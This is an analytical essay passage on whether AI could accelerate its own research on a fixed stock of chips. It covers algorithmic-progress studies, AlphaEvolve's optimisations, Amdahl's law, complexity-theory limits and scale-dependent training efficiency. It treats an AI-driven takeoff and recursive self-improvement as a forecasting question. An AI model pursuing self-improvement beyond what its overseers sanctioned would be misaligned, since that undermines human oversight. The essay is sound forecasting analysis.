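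Some of the gain came from rewriting programs to suit the chips. *Reflections on the Exascale Era* (Kothe, 2023) describes one such program, which simulates nuclear reactors. The old version followed each neutron from its creation to its end. On a graphics chip, many processors have to carry out the same instruction together, so those following short-lived neutrons waited for the few that lasted longer. The new version groups neutrons by what happens to them next, such as a collision, and processes each group together. It ran 4 to 10 times as fast. The improvement required a good understanding of the chips but no new physics, and an AI skilled at programming might find many like it.

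The earthquake team used its gains to attempt harder problems. According to Exascale Computing Project figures, its first large run simulated shaking at up to 3.7 vibrations per second and took 24 hours. Its largest run on Frontier, a newer machine, simulated up to 15 per second, included softer soil, and took 66 hours on more than twice as many nodes. Better algorithms helped the team use the chips more efficiently, but it still had a use for more compute.

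### Learned substitutes

A neural network can learn to imitate a slow simulation. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI processor. A conventional forecast can take hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of processors. GraphCast was also more accurate on about 90% of the measures its developers compared. Part of the difference in speed comes from the conventional model's finer grid, but the saving in computing time is still very large.

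GraphCast learned from almost four decades of past weather, which meteorologists had reconstructed by combining observations with a conventional simulation. Each new forecast also starts from an estimate of the current weather made in much the same way. GraphCast replaces the slow simulation of how today's weather develops into next week's, but it still needs measurements, and chaos still limits its forecasts.

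In chemistry, researchers run accurate quantum calculations on small groups of atoms, then use the results to train a model that predicts the forces between atoms. With this model, they can simulate far more atoms than with the quantum calculations alone. One team in the Exascale Computing Project automated this cycle for tungsten alloys, which might line the inside of a fusion reactor. Its program chose arrangements of atoms, ran the quantum calculations and trained the model within a day, without human help. Diachin says this cut development from weeks to hours. She doesn't say how much faster the learned model was than direct quantum calculation, and simulating the damage to a candidate material still took the equivalent of four days on the entire Frontier supercomputer.

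Whether a trained substitute for a full simulation saves compute depends on how often it will be used. Suppose a team needs 10,000 full simulations to train a substitute that uses a thousandth of the compute per run. Testing a million designs then takes as much compute as 11,000 full simulations, about a ninetieth of what simulating them all directly would take. For only a hundred designs, the substitute takes about a hundred times as much compute as direct simulation. It may also fail on designs unlike those it learned from, which are often the ones an inventor most wants to explore. Running full simulations of the most promising designs can catch some of these failures.

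### Data a simulation cannot supply

A Hex program has all the rules and the full board position. Roughly the same is true for mathematical proofs and small computer programs, so an AI can learn a lot in these fields from compute alone. A simulation of the physical world also needs the right equations and accurate starting conditions, and a finer grid often needs more detailed measurements. For example, the Exascale Computing Project notes that simulating faster vibrations in its earthquake model requires knowledge of ever smaller underground structures.

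Compute can help fill such gaps. The earthquake team has been developing a way to infer from recorded tremors what rock and soil they passed through. A better method could extract more information from each recording, but where nobody has placed instruments, the AI would still have to guess what the ground is like or wait for someone to measure it.

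## How much compute could better algorithms and code free up?

Sotala suggested that an AI short of chips could first become an expert programmer and computer scientist, then make its own software faster. The publicly known gains from AI speeding up software range from saving less than 1% of a company's computing to making single programs four times as fast. Some new algorithms in computer science have brought far larger gains, speeding up the solution of a problem more than decades of better chips did. But such discoveries are rare, and the algorithms for nearly half of the problems in computer science textbooks have barely improved since the first solution.

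### Growth rates and faster chips

The largest savings come from algorithms whose running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem. Sorting a list is a simple example. The most obvious methods compare nearly every item with every other, which takes about n² steps for n items. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. Merging single items back into a full list takes log2(n) rounds of about n steps each, so the total is about n × log2(n) steps.

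Suppose one chip performs a billion steps per second and another is a thousand times as fast.

| Items | Simple sort, slow chip | Simple sort, fast chip | Merge sort, slow chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond | 10 microseconds |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 1 second | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 12 days | 30 seconds |

The faster chip helps more than the better algorithm when sorting a thousand items, but with a billion, merge sort on the slow chip finishes more than 30,000 times faster than the simple method on the fast one. The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies, also cut the number of steps from n² to n × log(n).

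Sorting algorithms have little room to improve. Mathematicians have proved that any method based on comparing pairs of items needs about n × log2(n) comparisons to sort n items in the worst case. Radix sort avoids comparisons by sorting numbers digit by digit. But every method has to read the whole list, which takes at least one step per item, so none could be more than about 30 times faster than merge sort on a billion items.

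### How often algorithms have beaten hardware

To find out how typical such gains are, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, and counted an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with input size. They then compared the average yearly gain in 110 of the families with the gain in ordinary processors' speed between 1978 and 2017.

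| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems with about a trillion items. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% per year on average, because the computation required had grown exponentially with problem size until a new algorithm made it manageable.

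The yearly averages smooth out a few large jumps. For example, one family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The first solution, in 1977, took about n³ steps. Researchers reduced this to about n × log(n) within two years, and to about n in 1982. For a million numbers, the 1982 algorithm takes about a trillion times fewer steps than the first. The growth rate can't improve further, because an algorithm has to read every number at least once.

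Progress has also slowed. Researchers improved 34% of known algorithm families in the 1970s, but a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson could not tell whether the remaining algorithms were already optimal, the easy ideas had run out, or researchers had turned to approximate methods. An AI could not improve algorithms that are already optimal, but it could resume work that people had dropped. The study also left out approximate algorithms and programs that make better use of parallel processors, so it misses much of what makes modern software fast.

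Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at how well actual programs performed in logic puzzles, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning problems and machine learning. In many of these areas, better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs, for instance, had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for roughly half of that.

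Rates of progress varied widely between the areas. Grace's most reliable data came from competitions in Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, where a program decides whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 provided 190,074 timings on fixed hardware, and performance rose by 5–15% a year, a rate at which it doubles every 5 to 14 years. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which covers planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, doubled in speed every year.

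Grace warned that mixed integer programming drew attention because it was progressing so fast, and that figures chosen after the fact are optimistic. The SAT results are therefore a better guide to ordinary progress. Like Sherry and Thompson's results, they show that the largest improvements tended to be on the problems that took longest at first. Both studies describe research by people, and Grace expected AI researchers to be more productive.

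### What AI has found so far

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs by trial and error. Language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic test runs and scores each new version. The system includes promising versions in later prompts so the models can build on them. The method works only where a computer can quickly measure whether a program has improved.

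Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes several savings at Google. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up two kernels, which are small programs that perform basic operations on a chip. It made one of the kernels used to train the Gemini models 23% faster, and sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%. Optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

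The system also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or square tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The previous record for matrices of complex numbers was 49, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14.

The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds for large matrices, because a program can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 table of smaller ones and apply the method again at every level. For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, which have six levels, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. The number of multiplications grows as the width to the power 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method and 3 for the one taught in schools.

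A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported further results, some from outside companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, trained and ran its learned models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. At Google, AlphaEvolve cut by 20% the extra data that the Spanner database writes. It also took two days to find better rules for managing fast temporary memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Most of the gains inside Google were much smaller than those at Klarna and Schrödinger. One likely reason is that Google's engineers had already optimised their code heavily. Google DeepMind chose to publish these successes, so they are weak evidence of what a typical attempt would achieve.

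If AI were broadly improving algorithms, public records should show faster progress. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for this in seven long-running series of results and found no clear acceleration.

| Series | Recent progress | Contribution credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, a solver for planning problems | 1.4 times as fast after four yearly releases (2022–2025) | None |
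| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware (2013–2026) | One change that made it 0.6% faster |
| Hutter Prize for compressing text | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Training a small image model (CIFAR-10) | Latest accepted record cut the time by 23% | An AI system set the record |
| Training a small language model (nanoGPT) | About 700 times as fast as in 2019 | Five changes, a fairly small share of the gain |

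Gurobi's progress was much slower than the yearly doubling Grace found for some similar programs. By contrast, the discovery of security flaws accelerated sharply. The makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026.

METR called the lack of acceleration in optimisation "somewhat of a puzzle", because in January another team had used a simple model and very little compute to improve on the best known solutions to five such problems. People may have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws than on searches for faster algorithms. AI companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had run a training process that made token generation more than 15% more efficient, but it need not disclose such gains. The public record is therefore better evidence about chess programs and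 planning software than about the code inside AI companies.

### Better theorems and faster programs

Some of the most impressive discoveries save no compute. For example, the number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows, in theory, as a power of n, and nobody knows the lowest possible exponent. It can't be below 2, because the result has n² entries. Mathematicians have been lowering the proven upper limit since 1969. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) reduced it from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

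Finding the new limit required solving a large optimisation problem. The previous record came from a version with about 25,000 adjustable numbers. The team reformulated the problem to run in parallel on modern chips, which let them handle 7 million. The team's own optimisation method produced about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to that method produced the rest.

For matrices a million numbers wide, the lower power would save about 0.2% of the operations if everything else stayed the same. In practice it saves nothing, because the methods behind these records have such large constant factors that, as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had ever turned one into a working program. Computer scientists usually leave out constant factors when they describe how running time grows. A method that takes 1,000 × n × log2(n) steps grows more slowly than one that takes n², but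 the factor of 1,000 makes it slower for any list shorter than about 14,000 items. Sherry and Thompson checked 65% of their algorithm families and found that constant factors had generally not risen as growth rates improved. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception, and it matters for AI because language models use most of their compute to multiply matrices.

Another example is linear programming, which means finding the best plan, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses, when the goal and all the limits are simple sums. Geometrically, the possible plans form a many-sided solid, and one of its corners is the best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better. According to Communications of the ACM, the method puzzled researchers because they had shown that it should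 not work as well as it did. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this in 2001 by showing that the problems on which the method is slow are so finely tuned that small random changes to their numbers usually make them easy.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released two AI results on this subject, which Sophie Huiberts described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which researchers had sought for decades. This is an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Earlier methods that were guaranteed to be efficient took more steps when the numbers had more digits, but commercial solvers mostly use fixed-length numbers, so removing this dependence doesn't in itself make them faster. A polynomial guarantee can also be very loose. For a problem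 with a thousand variables, a guarantee of at most n^10 steps would still allow 10^30.

The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) had called the central open problem in its area that February. The conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of such a solid. Because it is false, the simplex method must take a very long route on some problems, however well it chooses each edge. Companies that use the method to plan deliveries won't notice a difference.

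Either kind of result could still lead to faster software later. Theorists have often first found an algorithm that has a good growth rate but is slow in practice, and others have then made it practical. AI might shorten this second stage considerably, since systems such as AlphaEvolve are good at writing and timing many versions of a program.

### Limits on how much faster a whole program can get

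Speeding up one part of a program leaves the time for the other parts unchanged. If a part takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the speedup of the whole program is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If 60% of the running time becomes ten times as fast, the program takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its old time, so it runs about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the improved part took no time at all, the program would run only 2.5 times as fast. After the tenfold improvement, the untouched parts take up 87% of the remaining time, so further work on the improved part would add very little speed.

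AlphaEvolve made one of Google's kernels 23% faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1%. This implies that the kernel had taken up roughly 5% of the training time, so even a kernel that took no time to run would have saved only about 5%. An AI could then turn to the next kernel, and the one after that, so Amdahl's law sets a firm limit only if some part of the work resists improvement.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same idea to AI that improves its own algorithms. In their example, training depends on two kinds of algorithm whose compute costs add up, and AI can improve only the second kind. With A1 and A2 as the efficiency of each kind, the overall efficiency A follows from:

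1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If A1 stays at 1 while AI raises A2, the benefit shrinks quickly.

| A2 | Overall efficiency | Overall gain if A2 rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

Better algorithms of the second kind make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements, so progress can speed up at first. But a hundredfold gain in A2 doesn't quite double overall efficiency, so this loop soon weakens. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a temporary acceleration that stalls unless AI also begins to improve the other kind of algorithm. They expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

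A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches its limit. A kernel that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. If training uses the shares of peak capacity that Epoch AI assumes, perfect code would make pretraining about three to seven times as fast and reinforcement learning five to twenty times as fast. Actual gains would be smaller because chips always lose some time to moving data.

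A gain of this size would still matter a great deal in a takeoff, since it would be like getting several times as many chips within weeks, but it could happen only once. The ceiling assumes that the program still has to perform the same operations, so a new algorithm that needs fewer could exceed it. Matrix multiplication is an extreme case. With the ordinary method, the number of operations grows as the cube of the matrix's width. Lowering that exponent from 3 to 2, the lowest conceivable, would save a factor of up to 10,000 for matrices 10,000 numbers wide. Nobody has proved this impossible, but after more than half a century of work, the methods with the lowest exponents are still useless in practice.

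### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory studies how many steps a problem requires, whatever algorithm is used. A proof in this field can show that a certain algorithm is impossible, so no AI could ever find it. Two important proofs appeared in 2026.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers with n rows grows faster than any fixed power of n. To calculate the permanent, one takes every way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiplies the chosen numbers and adds up the products. The determinant is the same except that it subtracts half of the products, which allows a shortcut that takes only about n³ steps.

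With the best known general method, each additional row roughly doubles the work, so a thousand times as many chips could handle only about ten more rows. An AI can't expect to find a method that avoids this kind of barrier using only additions and multiplications. However, the result covers only exact answers. If none of the numbers are negative, a fast randomized method can estimate the permanent to any desired accuracy.

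Approximation has limits too, some of which follow from the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, which Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximation's guarantee is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to do it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One of these optimisation problems is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe, then no fast method can guarantee 88% for every network.

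A program can do much better than 88% on most networks that people care about, because the limit applies to the hardest possible cases. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern, makes this difference between hard and ordinary cases central to its argument. It responds to the technologist Ramez Naam, who argued that most interesting problems become disproportionately harder as they grow, and that designing intelligence is probably one of them. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence designed, a team with twice the ability could design only √2, or about 1.4, times as much intelligence. By this reasoning, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers would produce a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

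Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get an equally intelligent successor, so the model can't be right as it stands. The broader objection is that hardness proofs usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases of a general problem, which an intelligent agent rarely needs. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet researchers have found the exact shortest route for a set of 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.0474% of the shortest for a map of 1,904,711 cities. An AI can also exploit special features of the cases it meets, or change the problem, as warehouse operators do when they mark the floor so that robots don't need good eyesight.

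Small advantages can also have large effects. By the essay's calculation, the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches. The program faced the same exponential growth in possible moves as Carlsen and only had to handle it somewhat better.

These arguments convincingly rebut the claim that complexity theory makes powerful AI impossible, but they don't show that an AI could find much better algorithms quickly. Even when nobody has proved that a better algorithm is impossible, finding one may take decades. Gwern also points out that an AI could overcome steep growth in difficulty by acquiring thousands or millions of times as much computing power, though in a short takeoff the extra power would have to come from existing chips.

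## Do efficiency gains in AI training depend on having more compute?

The training compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls every year, by a factor of three to ten according to most estimates. Much of that gain seems to come from a few methods that help more as developers use more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, the benefit of those methods would stop growing, and further gains would have to come from new methods. Researchers disagree about whether finding them takes large experiments.

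### How researchers measure efficiency

An efficiency gain is the training compute an old method needs divided by the compute a new method needs for the same result. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives this ratio for the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. In one comparison of translation systems, the best older system took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train, and a transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a 23-fold gain. In another, the figures were 1.2 × 10^21 and 2.3 × 10^19, a 52-fold gain.

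Such direct comparisons are rare, because companies don't train their largest models a second time with outdated methods. Most estimates of overall progress rely on models that different companies released at different times. One approach is to measure how fast the training compute used to reach a given level of capability falls. With few models, this can give absurd results. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, training would become 5^12, or about 244 million, times more efficient in a year.

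The other approach fits a statistical model to the data, which requires assumptions. In 2024, Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

### How fast has efficiency grown?

| Estimate | Part of training | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
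| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All training | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The second estimate comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% success. Within two families of open models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes, ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The best models' time horizons had been doubling every seven months, which multiplies them by 3.3 each year. With unchanged methods, that growth would have required about 14 times as much training compute each year. Training compute actually grew about fourfold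 a year, which leaves a factor of 3.5 for better methods. The estimate depends heavily on how well those two families represent other models.

The figure of 10 is Ho's personal guess after reviewing the evidence. It is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to make a pretrained model useful. Post-training has advanced rapidly, but companies publish little about the compute it takes.

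Better data also raises estimates of efficiency gains. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation lets developers reproduce existing capabilities with much less compute, but it doesn't by itself let a company surpass its best model with the same chips.

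Ho thinks better data, including text written by AI, accounts for most of the progress. If so, an AI could keep improving its successors by preparing better training data, without larger training runs, though generating and checking that data would take inference compute.

### Which inventions produced the gains?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. The 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. The team started with a small transformer of 3.6 million weights, changed one component at a time and measured how each change affected the compute it needed.

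| Improvement | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's updates, instead of simpler gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a different formula inside each artificial neuron | 1.17 times |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale signals | 1.09 times |
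| Different schedules for the learning rate | Less than 1.05 times |

The gains did not multiply as expected. Together, the changes made to transformers since 2017, excluding AdamW, should have made training 3.55 times as efficient, but a transformer with all of them was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. (Another reading of the same runs gives 2.7 times.) Gundlach and colleagues compare the test to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may perform worse there than in the Model T, so the test makes the modern engine look more important than it was.

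The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, with transformers. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a running memory, whereas a transformer compares each token directly with earlier ones. The team trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. For the best result at each level of compute C, they fitted:

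loss − 1.9 = a / C^k

The constant 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent k was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so ten times the compute improves a transformer as much as 24 times the compute improves an LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger.

At about 10^15 operations, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. By extrapolation, the gain was about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels (around 1.3 × 10^22 operations), a more than fourfold increase due to compute alone.

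### A method that looks worthless in a small test

The other large gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. Researchers at OpenAI had concluded in 2020 that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's study of a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the new rule saves, which gives these values:

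| Training compute (operations) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 times |
| 10^20 | 1.2 times |
| 10^21 | 1.8 times |
| 10^22 | 3.4 times |
| 10^23 | 7.3 times |
| 10^24 | 18 times |

A single test with 10^19 operations would have shown no benefit from a rule that reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten at a little over 2 × 10^23 operations. The formula assumes that developers followed the old rule exactly until they switched, and nobody knows how many did.

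Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, the transformer made training 352 times more efficient, the Chinchilla rule 3.7 times and everything else they included 2.6 times. These gains multiply to about 3,360 times. The 2024 estimate was 6.5 times higher, and better data or inventions they did not study might explain the difference. A developer training with only 10^16 operations would have gained a factor of about 20 over the same period, less than the 32 times they expect from ten years of Moore's law, the regular improvement in chips.

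Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as efficiency gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. The latest version of the paper gives 2.1 times a year at the frontier, and its total gain of 20 times for small developers works out at about 1.3 times a year.

These figures are very uncertain because the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below 2023 compute levels. If the measured difference between the two exponents is off by up to 25%, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. Varying the curves another way gives a range from 17 to more than 2 million times. The team also tuned its LSTMs less thoroughly than the field has tuned transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these variations.

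The study may understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. It counts mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's weights for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7 times with 10^22 operations and the other at 20 times with 10^20. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since a model that almost never solves a task gives training little to reward. But nobody has measured how its benefit changes with compute.

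Scale-dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on which algorithm is the baseline. Suppose companies train transformers with mixture of experts every year, increasing only their compute. If mixture of experts gives the same benefit at every scale, the models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers. Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising steadily for years after the last useful discovery, as long as compute keeps growing.

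### Do large gains need large experiments?

A method can be most useful at large scale and still take little compute to discover. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argued that the biggest advances have also needed a lot of compute to discover. His essay describes the work of Sanderson's team, which he was part of. The team calls an advance compute-independent if its benefit already appears at small scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, until a developer uses a lot of compute.

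The compute-independent advances include rotary encoding; layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a similar size; and FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out the transformer's comparisons between tokens. Together, the three reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 in a model of about 165 million weights. The compute-dependent advances include the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Josephson estimates that this group accounts for perhaps 99% of the total gain. If that is right, hardware controls would slow progress, and a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement without more chips, would be less likely.

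Critics replied that the experiments barely tested this. Multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent method the team tried, and it did not make training more efficient. But its purpose is to make a trained model more efficient to run, which the experiment did not measure. Engineers can also calculate the memory it saves without training anything.

The transformer doesn't fit the classification well either. Gundlach and colleagues found that it needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute even in tiny models. Its advantage grows with scale, but even a small experiment is large enough to show it. That would make the transformer compute-independent by Josephson's definition.

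*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers better evidence on how much compute it takes to discover new algorithms. It lists 36 inventions used to pretrain two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced those inventions.

| Invention | Year | Operations in the original experiments |
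|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 1 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts | 2024 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 |

One H100 chip running at full capacity could repeat all the original transformer experiments in about 11 hours. About half of the 36 inventions needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, which could be checked without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed hundreds or thousands of chips for brief tests.

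Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But he counts every invention equally, whereas Gundlach's results suggest that two of them, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, produced most of the efficiency gain. The transformer would have been possible under the GPT-2 limit. The Chinchilla study used far more compute than that limit allows, though a smaller version might have been enough.

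The published experiments also account for only part of the compute used, because papers usually leave out failed attempts, and later researchers often use more compute to confirm that a method works at scale. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would have planned their experiments more carefully. Excluding inventions that used negligible compute, the number of operations in the experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 operations by 2028, which is a lot for a university but 10 to 100 times less than the largest training runs of 2025.

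### Can small runs predict large ones?

Josephson accepts that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, but notes that what leading companies call a small run may now take dozens or hundreds of H100s.

A single small test can mislead in either direction. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Filtering out low-quality training data may be one of them. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps when compute is scarce, but with enough compute a model does best on unfiltered data.

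Training runs of several sizes show how a method's performance changes with compute. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But this forecast covered only one method, and choosing between two methods requires an accurate estimate of how the gap between them changes as compute grows.

For example, suppose a researcher compares the Chinchilla rule with the old rule at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations and finds gains of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8 times. The last tenfold increase in compute made the gain about 1.5 times larger. If the researcher assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same, they will predict a gain of about 6 times at 10^24 operations. The formula gives 18, so the prediction is too low, but it correctly favours the Chinchilla rule. The six runs together take about 2.2 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/450 of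 one run at 10^24.

In real experiments, noise and mistakes in method make this harder. The old rule was itself a trend fitted to small runs. Later researchers found that its exponents were wrong partly because the models were so small, and partly because the team had left some weights out of its count and used an unsuitable learning-rate schedule. An AI that avoided such mistakes might have found the better rule earlier, with much less compute than DeepMind used.

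Gundlach's own extrapolation is also more reliable about which method is better than about how much better it is. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25% makes the predicted total several times larger or smaller, but the transformer stays far ahead. Small runs therefore seem good enough for choosing which methods deserve a larger test. They are less reliable for ranking several promising methods, and they can't reveal a benefit that appears only above a certain size. Whether more research labour could make up for fewer large tests is a separate dispute.

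### What a fixed stock of chips would change

Any takeoff on today's chips would start with the scale-dependent efficiency gains that companies have already achieved. Those gains would stop growing once companies could no longer make training runs larger. A company could enlarge a run by moving chips from other uses, but only until it had no more to move.

Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach's results to estimate how much efficiency gains depend on growing compute. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. If compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months, and nearly all of that progress would have come from one invention, the transformer.

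Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the quality of algorithms, A, helps only up to the level of training compute, T:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company has more chips. In this case, AI researchers could find excellent algorithms and still have to wait for the hardware to use them.

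But companies may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If their supply of chips had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that get more out of a training run of a given size, as university laboratories already do. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could do the same, but there is little evidence of how much they would find, because the leading companies have never had to work that way for long.

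Researchers may also be able to discover different algorithms at today's scale. Forethought suggests that some methods become useful, and therefore noticeable, only once training runs are large enough. If so, researchers in a takeoff that begins with runs of 10^27 operations could find better algorithms than any they could have found at 10^18, even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

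## Can more research labour make up for fewer experiments?

Once AI systems can do research, a company could have thousands of times as much research labour as before, but it would still have to test ideas on the same chips. How much faster its research would go depends on how well the extra labour can replace experiments. Under assumptions that researchers take seriously, a thousand times as much labour could make research from twice to hundreds of times as fast. The main attempt to estimate this from AI companies' records produced opposite results depending on how the researchers counted experiments.

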